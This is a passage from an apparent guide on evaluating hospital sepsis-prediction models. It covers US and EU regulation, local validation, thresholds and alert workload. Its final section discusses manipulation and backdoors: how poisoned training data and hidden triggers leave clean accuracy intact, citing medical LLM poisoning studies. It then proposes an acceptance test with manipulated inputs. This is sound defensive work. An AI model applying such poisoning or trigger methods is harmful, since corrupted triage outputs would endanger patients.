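A clearance describes the product at one point in time. If a company expects to change its model, it can ask FDA to agree to a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will test each one, and their benefits and risks. If FDA agrees, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

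According to its database, FDA has authorised no such plan for the TREWS flag. Bayesian Health must therefore assess whether each change needs a new submission, and document the change either way. The company has a plan for monitoring performance after sale, investigating any decline and informing users. A buyer should ask to see the monitoring results and check whether the version on offer is the one in the study.

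### Sepsis models supplied inside a record system

Epic's sepsis model comes with record software that many hospitals already use, so a hospital may be able to switch it on without the scrutiny that a separate purchase would get. Its regulatory status is hard to establish. The FDA has a product code for software that helps predict or diagnose sepsis. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA data, lists only two products under that code, TREWS and the ImmunoScore. Neither comes from Epic or any other vendor of record systems.

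This does not prove that Epic's model lacks clearance, because FDA could have filed it under another code. But the guidance describes sepsis alerts as devices, so a hospital is entitled to ask Epic for a file number or its legal reason for not having one. Until Epic answers, the hospital should assume that FDA has not reviewed the model's accuracy. The same question applies to the Epic Deterioration Index, which the New Jersey hospitals used for calling their rapid-response teams.

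Another federal rule has given hospitals some information about these built-in models. Hospitals need a certified record system to avoid reductions in their Medicare payments, and the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs the certification programme. A 2024 rule, known as HTI-1, required developers to provide "source attributes", often called a model card, for any predictive tool they supplied as part of a certified system. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification* explains that this information was meant to show hospitals how a developer had built, trained and validated the tool.

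A developer had to disclose information about accuracy but did not have to reach any particular level of accuracy. The developer also had to assess and manage risks to qualities such as validity, robustness and security, but it did this itself, and ONC did not test the model.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these requirements. The American Hospital Association asked it to keep them, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The final rule, HTI-5, published on 28 October 2026, removes the requirements but leaves out many of the other cuts ONC had proposed. From 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or carry out the risk management work, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*. ONC made this change partly because developers reported that most clinical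 users did not engage with the information.

That may be true of nurses and doctors on a busy ward, but it is a poor reason to withhold the information from the people who approve a model, who need it a few times a year. Few others in the hospital could obtain it. A hospital with a built-in model should save the current model card before the duty ends. It can still ask for updates afterwards, but many of the removed capabilities are likely to depend on contracts, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026).

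ONC kept the security and privacy requirements for record systems, which cover features such as logins and audit logs. These can help trace who entered a false value, but they do not test how a sepsis model responds to it. If a built-in model has no FDA clearance, after 28 December neither federal programme requires its vendor to show a hospital how accurate it is.

### European duties from 2027 and 2028

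The EU's AI Act places extra duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include emergency patient triage systems, which the Act names directly, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment under EU device law. Much of the software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs such an assessment. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, has postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act names and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An emergency triage model could fit both descriptions, so a hospital should ask which date its vendor is working to.

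Article 15 of the Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but sets no minimum sensitivity or PPV. The provider, usually the vendor, must state the accuracy and how it was measured in the instructions for use. Robustness means the system should cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. If a model keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that the model's biased outputs will corrupt later training data. This requirement would cover a sepsis model that learns from nurses' ratings of its alerts.

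The cybersecurity duty is unusually specific. It requires the provider to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. "Where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much protection a particular product needs, and the article sets no test or pass mark.

A substantial change to a high-risk system requires a new assessment, unless the system keeps learning and the provider specified the change at the first assessment. This exception resembles the American change control plan. An outside body assesses most medical devices above the lowest risk class, but the provider can assess an emergency triage system itself if the system is not also a medical device.

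The Act may not cover every model that hospitals already use. It generally applies to systems on the market before the duties start only if their design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. A hospital buying a model in 2026 may therefore have to ask for the evidence in its contract.

### Voluntary playbooks and certification

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) is an American membership group of health systems, technology companies, researchers and patient advocates. On 27 May 2026, it released a set of playbooks with baseline controls for hospitals that use AI (Coalition for Health AI, 2026). They cover eight areas: policy, organisational structure, resources, management over the AI's life cycle, risk assessment, data management, third parties, and training and feedback.

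The playbooks also provide a framework for a voluntary certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. When CHAI released them, the Joint Commission was still developing the certification and expected to release it soon. If a vendor or partner claims to have it, a hospital should therefore ask for the certificate, its date and its scope.

Both concern how an organisation manages AI. A hospital with a good approval committee, trained staff and clear responsibilities could follow the playbooks closely and still run a sepsis model that performs badly on its wards. They are probably most useful for checking that someone in the hospital is responsible for answering each question in this section.

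### Whether anyone requires adversarial testing

Abtahi and colleagues state that adversarial robustness testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model fail, is "rarely mandated" for clinical AI. This is largely true of duties that already apply. FDA reviews a connected device's cybersecurity, which can include attempts to break into it, but neither the law nor the TREWS summary specifies a test with poisoned training data or misleading patient records. The old ONC rule required developers to consider robustness and security but did not prescribe such a test, and ONC has now removed that requirement.

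The claim fits the EU's text less well. Article 15 names the main kinds of attack and requires measures against them where appropriate, and a provider would find it hard to show that those measures work without testing them. But these duties do not yet apply, and the level of testing they will require in practice is still uncertain.

None of these regimes requires a test on the buyer's own patients before go-live, even though accuracy can vary considerably between hospitals.

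| Regime | Average accuracy | Local accuracy | Manipulation | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA clearance | FDA reviews the company's study | Only if the hospital was a study site | FDA reviews cybersecurity, with no set test for misleading inputs | New submission for significant changes, unless FDA agreed to them in advance |
| Exempt decision support in the US | No FDA review | No | No | No |
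| ONC certification until 27 December 2026 | Developer discloses its own results | No | Developer assesses its own robustness and security risks | Developer keeps its disclosures up to date |
| ONC certification from 28 December 2026 | No | No | Security of the record system only | No |
| EU high-risk duties, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Provider declares accuracy, with no fixed minimum | No | Measures against named attacks, where appropriate | New assessment for substantial changes, with an exception for planned ones |
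| CHAI playbooks (voluntary) | Hospital's own responsibility | Hospital's own responsibility | No separate area, but risk assessment could include it | Hospital's life-cycle management |

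## Testing the model on the hospital's own patients

Hospitals usually have to test for themselves how a triage model performs on their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) write in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that health systems commonly adopt sepsis models without validating them internally, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues. Published tests cover few of the hospitals that use these models. Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025. A review of outside tests of Epic's prediction tools up to that month found results from only 34 sites, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Other hospitals may have tested the tools without publishing the results.

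A local test can follow the eight steps below. The stopping conditions are suggestions. Each hospital should write down its own limits before it sees any results, because it will be tempted to relax them for a product it has already paid for.

| Step | What the hospital does | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Definition | Agrees how to decide afterwards who had the condition | Doctors reviewing the same records often disagree |
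| 2. Past records | Runs the model on old records, next to the score already in use | For the same number of alerts, it finds no more cases than the existing score |
| 3. Silent trial | Runs the model on live data and hides the output from staff | Many patients get no score, or most true alerts come after treatment has begun |
| 4. Threshold | Lists sensitivity and PPV at each possible threshold | No threshold finds enough cases with a tolerable number of false alerts |
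| 5. Workload | Counts alerts per shift, including the busiest shifts | Staff could not answer them in time |
| 6. Subgroups | Compares sensitivity between groups of patients | The model misses clearly more cases in one group |
| 7. First wards | Turns the alerts on in a few wards | Staff ignore the alerts or neglect other patients to answer them |
| 8. Outcomes | Compares deaths, treatment and delays with wards that are still waiting | No benefit by an agreed date |

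### Deciding who had sepsis

To count false sepsis alerts, researchers must first decide which patients had sepsis. No single test settles this, so they use rules that combine vital signs, laboratory results and doctors' orders. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, applied three such rules to 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern United States. They used the same patients and the same scores from version 2 of Epic's model each time. The PPVs in the table are for thresholds that balance sensitivity against specificity.

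| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases | AUROC | PPV | Median warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | US hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11.4%, but the two figures come from different definitions of sepsis. SEP-1 gives the best AUROC but a much lower PPV than Sepsis-3, largely because it counts fewer than half as many patients as septic. The hospital should choose the definition that matches what it wants staff to do in response to an alert. If an alert is supposed to start antibiotics, for example, the definition should identify patients who needed them.

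Sepsis-3 and the Adult Sepsis Event also miss some cases because they count a patient as septic only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. If the model flags a patient with sepsis whom no doctor suspects or treats, both rules count the alert as false, even though it is the most valuable kind the model can raise. To find such cases, two doctors who cannot see the model's scores should review a random sample of records, including some without alerts. How often they disagree will also indicate how precise the rest of the test can be. If they disagree about one patient in five, a difference of a few percentage points between two models is little evidence that one is better.

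### The Michigan results as a table of counts

The best-known local test comes from the University of Michigan's hospital. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the first version of Epic's model on 38,455 hospitalizations, 2,552 of them with sepsis. Epic had built the model from 405,000 encounters at three health systems. At a threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. It therefore flagged 843 sepsis cases and raised false alerts in 6,128 hospitalizations.

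| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. Of its 6,971 alerts, 843 were true, a PPV of 12%, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. As the bottom row shows, an alert raised a patient's chance of having sepsis only from 6.6% to 12.1%, and the absence of an alert lowered it only to 5.4%.

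A hospital should ask for these four counts from every test, because summary measures are easy to misread. The model's AUROC in Michigan was 0.63. TechTarget's *Epic's pediatric sepsis model misses two-thirds of ED cases* reports this as correctly flagging sepsis risk 63% of the time, which is nearly twice the model's real sensitivity.

Michigan's result was in line with other outside tests of the first version. Earlier outside tests cited by Tuttle and colleagues found AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, and the Northwell Health researchers who reviewed Epic's tools calculated an average of 0.65. They also found that outside results were consistently lower than Epic's own. The average was 0.79 for the Epic Deterioration Index, which the New Jersey hospitals use to call their rapid-response teams.

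### Epic's reply and the second version

Responding to the Northwell review in a statement to TechTarget, Epic said that most of the studies had tested first-generation models. It said that hospitals can adapt its current sepsis model to their own patients and that independent researchers had validated this model at four health systems. Epic also agreed that models benefit from local validation.

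The four-system study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 encounters, largely supports Epic on the first point. Version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 ran silently, so both versions scored the same patients. With thresholds set at each site so that each version found 60% of sepsis cases, 7% to 14% of version 1's alerts were true, compared with 13% to 26% of version 2's. Version 2 was better at every site and every threshold. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025.

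All four sites had fine-tuned version 2 on their own past patients, but their results still differed widely. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Health system | Threshold that finds 60% of cases | AUROC | PPV | Sepsis cases left out of the test | Sensitivity if those cases count as missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 30% | 42% |
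| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 15% | 51% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 20% | 48% |

Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would therefore have found fewer than 60% of the test cases in Michigan and more than 60% at Emory, where it would also have produced more false alerts than a threshold of 37.

The cases left out were patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arriving, before a blood count was available. Epic considers version 2's scores unreliable for such patients. An alert might have added little for many of them, since they were visibly ill from the start, but a hospital that expects the model to screen everyone on arrival needs to know about the gap. Other products can have similar gaps. COMPOSER, for example, withholds its score from patients whose data looks unlike its training data,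 including some with sepsis. A local test should separately count septic patients who received no score, since leaving them out makes the sensitivity look better than it is.

Wong and colleagues think version 2 is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay. Michigan and Oregon, where the AUROC was lowest, contributed only large specialist hospitals, with sicker patients and longer stays. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 encounters, the first version also did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A cancer centre should therefore be especially wary of results from a general hospital.

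### Alerts that arrive after the doctor

Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The model's score crosses the alert threshold at 11:00, and at noon a blood result completes the formal criteria for sepsis. This would usually be counted as an hour's warning, even though the doctor had acted an hour before the alert. The first version of Epic's model even used antibiotic orders as an input, so part of its apparent ability to predict sepsis could come from doctors' own suspicions.

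Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured the effect in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. When they included predictions from the whole hospital stay, the first version had an AUROC of 0.87. The AUROC fell to 0.62 when they kept only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when they also removed predictions made after clinicians had begun to act. A vendor could therefore have accurately reported an AUROC of 0.87 for a model that was useless as an early warning.

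AUROC also hides the timing of alarms in other fields. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) found that alarms for language model failures could have equal AUROCs and still differ greatly in how often they came before the failure.

Version 2 does much better on this test. When Wong and colleagues moved the deadline earlier, to the first order for antibiotics, a body-fluid culture or a lactate test (a blood test often ordered when doctors suspect sepsis), the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. Among the cases version 2 found, the median warning time before that first order ranged from 1.4 hours at Emory to 7.1 hours in Michigan.

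The results from Mass General Brigham are a little less clear. Dutta and colleagues write that the model lost no significant accuracy before clinicians recognised sepsis, under any of the three definitions. That fits their results for cultures and antibiotics. But when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order, the AUROC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. A related measure of how many alerts are true improved, so the mix of patients had probably changed too, and the fall may overstate the problem. A hospital can avoid some of this difficulty by recording three timestamps for every true alert: when the score crossed the threshold, when a clinician first ordered a test or treatment for sepsis, and when the patient met the definition. It can then easily calculate the share of true alerts that came before the first order.

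### Running a silent trial

Testing on old records can hide delays and gaps in the live data. If a nurse measures a breathing rate at 08:00 but enters it at 09:30, a later analysis may treat the value as available from 08:00. A laboratory result may be stored in a field that the live model does not read. A silent trial exposes these problems because the model must calculate its score from the data available to it at the time.

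Testing a model silently, without sending alerts to staff, also keeps it from influencing its own results. Wong and colleagues studied version 2 while it was already sending alerts, and they acknowledge that this could have inflated its measured accuracy. An alert can prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the Sepsis-3 definition, so the alert may count as true. They found no significant change in the recorded sepsis rate, which makes a large effect less likely. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

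Mass General Brigham ran a silent trial of version 2, which it had trained on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023 and then frozen. From March to August 2024, the model scored every adult patient, and the record system stored the scores without showing them to clinicians. At a threshold of 9, the model found 82.4% of Sepsis-3 cases, and 21.2% of all encounters triggered at least one alert. Spread evenly over nine hospitals and 168 days, that would be about 28 newly flagged patients per hospital per day, roughly 3 of them with sepsis. The positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold.

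The trial also shows that including many low-risk patients can raise a model's overall score. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and only 374 of these 135,163 patients had sepsis. These patients are easy to rank below the seriously ill. The AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. For predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, it was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital that plans to send alerts only to its wards should judge the model by its ward results.

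The number of sepsis cases determines how long a trial needs to last. If the true sensitivity is $s$ and the hospital wants a margin of error of $m$ either way, it needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times s(1-s)}{m^2}$$

cases. For a sensitivity of 80% and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is 246 cases. A hospital with ten cases a week would need almost six months. A margin of 10 points requires only 62 cases, or about six weeks, which is enough to reject a very bad model but not to choose between two decent ones.

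Some clinicians will be uneasy about hiding a warning from colleagues treating the patient. Until the hospital has tested the model, nobody knows whether the warning would help, but the trial team should agree in advance what to do if the ward seems to have overlooked a patient in danger.

### Choosing a threshold the staff can work with

Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke University in North Carolina, provides some of the best evidence that a model can work outside the hospital where it was developed. In *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 encounters from 2020 and 2021 at four emergency departments in Ohio. They did not retrain the model, which had been trained on Duke patients from 2014 and 2015. Its AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, compared with 0.882 and 0.943 in two earlier tests at Duke, and it performed similarly for Black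 and white patients. Some of the researchers had helped develop the model, and the test used past records, so an independent silent trial would be stronger evidence. The researchers also excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within the first hour.

Even with such consistent ranking, each site would need to decide on its own threshold. With thresholds set so that 20% of alerts were true, the model found 76% of cases at the largest department but only 27% at Green, a small department without its own hospital. Green also had the highest AUROC of the four, so a buyer who compared AUROCs would have expected the model to work best there.

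At the largest department, a threshold of 0.1 found almost every case, with an average warning of 7.1 hours, but it produced 147 alerts a day, of which only 2.1% were true. Raising the threshold to 0.6 cut this to 29 alerts a day, of which 20% were true, but the model found only 84% of cases and the average warning fell to 4.2 hours.

The paper is inconsistent about the workload, however. Its results section gives 7 alerts a day for the same department at a PPV of 20%, while its discussion gives 29. One nurse could probably answer 7 alerts a day alongside other work, but 29 might need a dedicated post. The hospital should count the alerts in its own silent trial. Valan and colleagues recommend setting the threshold after such a trial, with front-line clinicians checking whether the flagged patients deserve a review.

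Daily averages also don't show the busiest hours. At all four sites in the study of version 2, alerts were most frequent just after patients arrived and became less frequent later. An emergency department that admits most of its patients in the evening will get most of its alerts then, when its nurses are busiest. The hospital should base its alert limit on a busy evening shift, not the daily average. In the same study, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours substantially reduced their number, but the remaining alerts were no more accurate than before. To catch one case of sepsis within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to manage or silence between 21 and 35 alerts.

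A hospital can respond differently to different high scores. *Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Children* describes a model with two thresholds, which its developers tested silently during 2019. The higher threshold triggers an "Alert", which asks for a bedside examination and is more often right. The lower one catches more cases but only makes the team "Aware" of a possible problem. This suits a hospital that wants high sensitivity but cannot send someone to every flagged patient, provided that staff look at the "Aware" list.

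### Suppressing alarms with a statistical guarantee

Syed and Yasaei tried to determine how many intensive care alarms software can safely silence. Their model analyzes the waveforms around each alarm for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous heart rhythm, and estimates the chance that the alarm is genuine. The software then suppresses alarms for which this estimate is below a threshold. The method guarantees, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of the suppressed alarms are genuine.

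The method, called Learn-then-Test, works as follows:

1. Before looking at any results, write down a list of possible thresholds. The main list had 885 combinations of two thresholds, one for the chance that the alarm is genuine and one for the reliability of the signals. A simpler list had 59 thresholds for the chance alone.
2. Take alarms that experts have labelled as genuine or false and that the model did not learn from. For each threshold, count how many the software would suppress and how many of those are genuine.
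3. From these counts, calculate the highest rate of genuine alarms that is still plausible.
4. Reject every threshold for which that rate is above 5%. From the rest, choose the one that suppresses the most false alarms.

The third step has to be stricter when the list is longer, because one of many thresholds is likely to look safe by luck. If none of the suppressed alarms in the sample is genuine, a single threshold needs about 60 suppressed alarms to pass. Each threshold needs about 140 when the list has 59 thresholds, and about 190 when it has 885. A longer list can therefore lead to a worse result. In a hard version of the test, which used one set of alarms to choose the threshold and another to check it, the list of 885 combinations passed in 1 of 15 runs and the list of 59 passed in 6.

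The extra strictness is worth having because when Syed and Yasaei simply chose the threshold that looked safe on the labelled alarms, it exceeded the 5% limit on new alarms in two-thirds of the runs.

On the final test set of 482 alarms, the software with the list of 59 suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones, averaged over three trained versions of the model. The worst version suppressed 3 of the 137 genuine alarms. In a unit where most of these alarms are false, staff would hear far fewer alarms, with a small risk that the software would suppress a genuine one.

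The guarantee limits the share of *suppressed* alarms that are genuine, but a doctor would want to know what share of *genuine* alarms the software suppresses. The two shares can be very different. In a larger set of tests, which used the list of 885 and a limit of 10% instead of 5%, the software met its limit but still suppressed 690 of 4,323 genuine alarms, or 16%.

The guarantee is also an average over all alarms, so it can fail for some groups of patients. Of the 213 alarms suppressed for patients with no usable pulse signal from a fingertip or artery, 16 (7.5%) were genuine, which is over the limit. A unit could choose not to suppress alarms when that signal is missing. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but the recordings contained more than two alarms each on average, and alarms from one patient tend to be similar. Syed and Yasaei checked this with an approximate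 method, which changed none of their decisions but does not restore the guarantee.

The study used stored recordings rather than live patients. A hospital that wanted the same guarantee would need labelled alarms of its own, because the guarantee covers only alarms like those in the sample. The final test used 1,661 labelled alarms to set the threshold. If two experts each spent two minutes on every alarm, labelling that many would take about 110 hours of their combined time.

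### Children and other subgroups

Epic sells a separate sepsis model for children, developed at Nationwide Children's Hospital. In October 2026, a study in *JAMA Pediatrics* tested it on 166,943 emergency visits at eight sites in New York. Only 189 of the children had sepsis, or about one in 880. The model flagged 36% of them within 24 hours of arrival, and its PPV was 3%, according to TechTarget. Its sensitivity was 30% for alerts that came early enough to predict sepsis.

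These percentages imply about 68 cases found, 121 missed and 2,200 false alerts. The model raised a false alert for only about 1.3% of children without sepsis, a specificity of close to 99%. HealthDay's *AI Might Help Predict Sepsis Risk Among Sick Kids* (2025) describes a different model for children. Its developers also reported a limited PPV and attributed this to the rarity of sepsis. The low PPV is therefore a weak argument against Epic's model in particular, but the 121 missed cases are a much stronger one.

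TechTarget also reports a negative predictive value of 99%, meaning that a child without an alert almost certainly does not have sepsis. But because 99.9% of the children do not have sepsis, a model that never raised an alert would score just as well.

Epic replied that the study used the Phoenix criteria for sepsis, which differ from those of its model, and that each organisation validates and configures the model for its own patients. The first point is reasonable, since the Mass General Brigham results show how much a definition can matter, but it is still unclear how many of the 121 children the model would have found under another definition. Epic also pointed to a 2025 study in which children with sepsis at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta received intravenous fluids significantly faster after the hospital introduced the model. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric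 artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025), which appears to be that study, describes an alert that interrupted nurses and led clinicians to call a "sepsis huddle", a quick team discussion where staff could reject a false alert. The huddle may have helped as much as the model, and faster fluids, though a good sign, do not show how many children the model missed.

Sensitivity was only 22% for Black children, and it was also lower for children under five and at smaller hospitals. A single hospital would rarely have enough cases to check whether the same is true of its own patients. The eight sites had about 24 cases each. With 24 cases and a sensitivity of 36%, the margin of error is 19 percentage points either way, and it would be wider for a subgroup. For a condition this rare, a hospital needs to pool its results with other hospitals' or collect several years of its own past records.

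Adult sepsis is common enough for a large health system to compare groups. Wong and colleagues found no group of adults for which version 2 was clearly worse after accounting for differences in sepsis rates. But they compared AUROCs, and a group with a normal AUROC can still have more missed cases at the threshold the hospital uses, so the hospital should compare sensitivity at that threshold. If the model fails in one group, the hospital can switch it off for those patients and keep their existing screening.

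### Starting on a few wards and measuring outcomes

A silent trial cannot show whether alerts help patients, because nobody responds to them. There is less evidence on whether alerts help than on whether they are accurate. The main evidence for COMPOSER is *Impact of a Deep Learning Sepsis Prediction Model on Quality of Care and Survival* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), which found that the share of sepsis patients who died in hospital was 1.9 percentage points lower after the model went live than before. If the model caused the whole difference, it saved about one life for every 53 patients with sepsis.

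Epic's first version also produced a favourable result, despite its poor accuracy elsewhere. Cull and colleagues (2023) reported that the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after one hospital introduced an alert based on it. Dutta and colleagues consider that study highly prone to bias because it used billing codes to identify sepsis patients and because greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases.

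As in the New Jersey study, milder cases could account for some of the fall. Suppose that 15 of 100 sepsis patients die in the year before the alerts start. The next year, 15 of 100 similar patients die, but the alerts also prompt doctors to diagnose sepsis in 30 more patients, most of whom would have recovered without a diagnosis. One of those 30 dies. The death rate falls from 15% to 12.3% (16 of 130), although the alerts saved nobody. Any before-and-after study of sepsis deaths can have this problem, including the one on COMPOSER, where the whole fall was smaller than the 2.7 percentage points in this example.

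A hospital can test the model better at little extra cost by introducing it on a few wards and adding the others in random order, a few each month. The wards still waiting serve as a comparison with the same season, staffing and training. The hospital should count deaths among all patients on each ward, because that total does not depend on which patients are diagnosed with sepsis. However, most of those patients never had sepsis, so a real benefit will be hard to detect in one hospital. The hospital can get an earlier answer by measuring how long staff take to reach a flagged patient, how many patients without an infection receive antibiotics, and whether response times for other emergencies get worse.

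## Testing for deliberate manipulation before go-live

A triage model can do well on every test with ordinary patient records and still be easy to manipulate, because an attacker looks for the values that mislead the model most. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gives an extreme example. A simple model for telling malignant breast samples from benign ones had an AUROC above 0.99. When software shifted every measurement by a fixed amount in the most harmful direction, the AUROC fell almost to 0, meaning the model ranked nearly every benign sample as more suspicious than the malignant ones.

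A hospital therefore needs a separate test for manipulation before any ward receives alerts. Such a test can find many weaknesses but cannot rule out a backdoor.

### Why a backdoor can pass every ordinary test

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented* (2026) defines two measures that researchers use to describe a backdoored model. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs the model gets right. The attack success rate is how often the model gives the attacker's chosen output when the input contains the trigger. A hospital can measure clean accuracy, but it can measure the attack success rate only if it knows the trigger.

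Testers have almost no chance of guessing the trigger. The intensive-care models that Joe and colleagues attacked read 17 measurements an hour for 48 hours, or 816 values per patient. A trigger made of just three unusually high values could be any of about 90 million combinations. Models that read clinical notes have the same weakness. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes BadCLM, a backdoor in models that predict hospital deaths from notes. It left their accuracy on ordinary notes intact.

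Benchmark scores don't help much either, because a hospital would struggle to recognise a drop. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 61.2% on a set of medical research questions after fine-tuning on poisoned drug advice and 67.7% after fine-tuning on clean advice. But a hospital would have no clean copy for comparison, and the study's three clean models scored from 61.6% to 67.7%, so 61.2% would hardly stand out.

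In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data poisoning* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a training dataset with medical misinformation. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard benchmarks stayed the same, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Alber and colleagues also built a filter that compares a model's answers with a database of medical facts, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful ones. A filter like this cannot check a deterioration score, because a database of medical facts does not show whether a particular patient is getting worse.

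Someone with access to a model's weights could look there for traces of poisoning. Yang and colleagues compared models trained on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned samples and found that the largest weights added by fine-tuning grew with the poisoned share. But a backdoor made with a few hundred records among a million, a far smaller share, might leave no visible trace.

A hospital that trains its own model can at least test its data checks. It can add a few hundred marked, harmless false records to a copy of the training data and see whether anyone notices. If nobody does, an attacker's records could get through as well.

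### An acceptance test on a copy of the system

The hospital can run the test on a copy of the whole system, from data entry to the alert screen, using synthetic or de-identified records. The copy must not be able to page real staff, and the test records must never enter the training data.

American hospitals already test medication warnings in a similar way. Under a programme run by the Leapfrog Group, a patient safety organisation, hospitals enter simulated patients and prescriptions into their own record systems and check whether the systems warn the prescriber. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* explains that experts based the prescriptions on real errors that had seriously harmed or killed patients. Testing the hospital's own installation matters because a local setting can switch off a warning that works in the vendor's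 demonstration.

The table gives six tests for a triage model. Clinicians should write down the expected result of each one before it starts.

| Test | Example | Measure to record | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible or contradictory values | A temperature of 370, or a pulse of 0 beside a normal breathing rate | Share of these values the system rejects or flags | The system uses them in a score, or withholds the score without notifying anyone |
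| Plausible small changes | A breathing rate of 20 entered as 21 | Share of patients who cross the alert threshold, in each direction | More patients cross it than when two nurses measure the same patients |
| Disagreement with a second sensor | A live heart tracing beside an old fingertip pulse signal | Alarms created and alarms silenced, counted separately | The system silences a real alarm without reporting the disagreement |
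| Invented findings in notes | One added sentence about an abnormal result that does not exist | Share of notes whose urgency changes | The urgency changes and no step makes staff check the source |
| Unauthorised changes of settings | An ordinary account tries to lower the threshold | Changes accepted, and minutes until the clinical owner is notified | Any accepted change, or no notification within the agreed time |
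| Surge of alerts | 30 alerts an hour, including a few simulated emergencies | Waiting time for the simulated emergencies | A wait longer than the limit clinicians set |

Some patients will cross the threshold after a small change even if the model is sound. In NEWS2, a breathing rate of 20 breaths a minute adds no points and a rate of 21 adds two, so one more breath a minute can trigger an alert for a patient already close to the threshold. This is why the comparison with two nurses is useful.

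Another measure is how much the output changes. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) applies this measure to software that recommends sepsis treatment. The researchers added random noise to creatinine, a blood value that should have little effect on the recommendation, and left the circulation measurements unchanged. They then calculated the average change in the recommendation, which should be close to zero.

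A model that ignores its inputs would pass this test, so the hospital also has to check that large changes in the inputs move the score. Pias, Afrose and colleagues did this with models that predict hospital deaths in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025). They created most of their 177,507 test cases by taking the records of five intensive-care patients with healthy readings and pushing vital signs into dangerous ranges. Depending on the model, only 22% to 38% of the cases with one dangerous vital sign got a high-risk prediction. For very fast breathing, one model's average predicted risk of death was 5%, below its alert threshold of 22%.

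Those percentages may make the models look worse than they are. Pias and colleagues labelled any patient with persistently dangerous readings as a death, and doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases. Many real patients with one bad reading survive. A fairer acceptance test would require the score to rise clearly as a reading gets worse.

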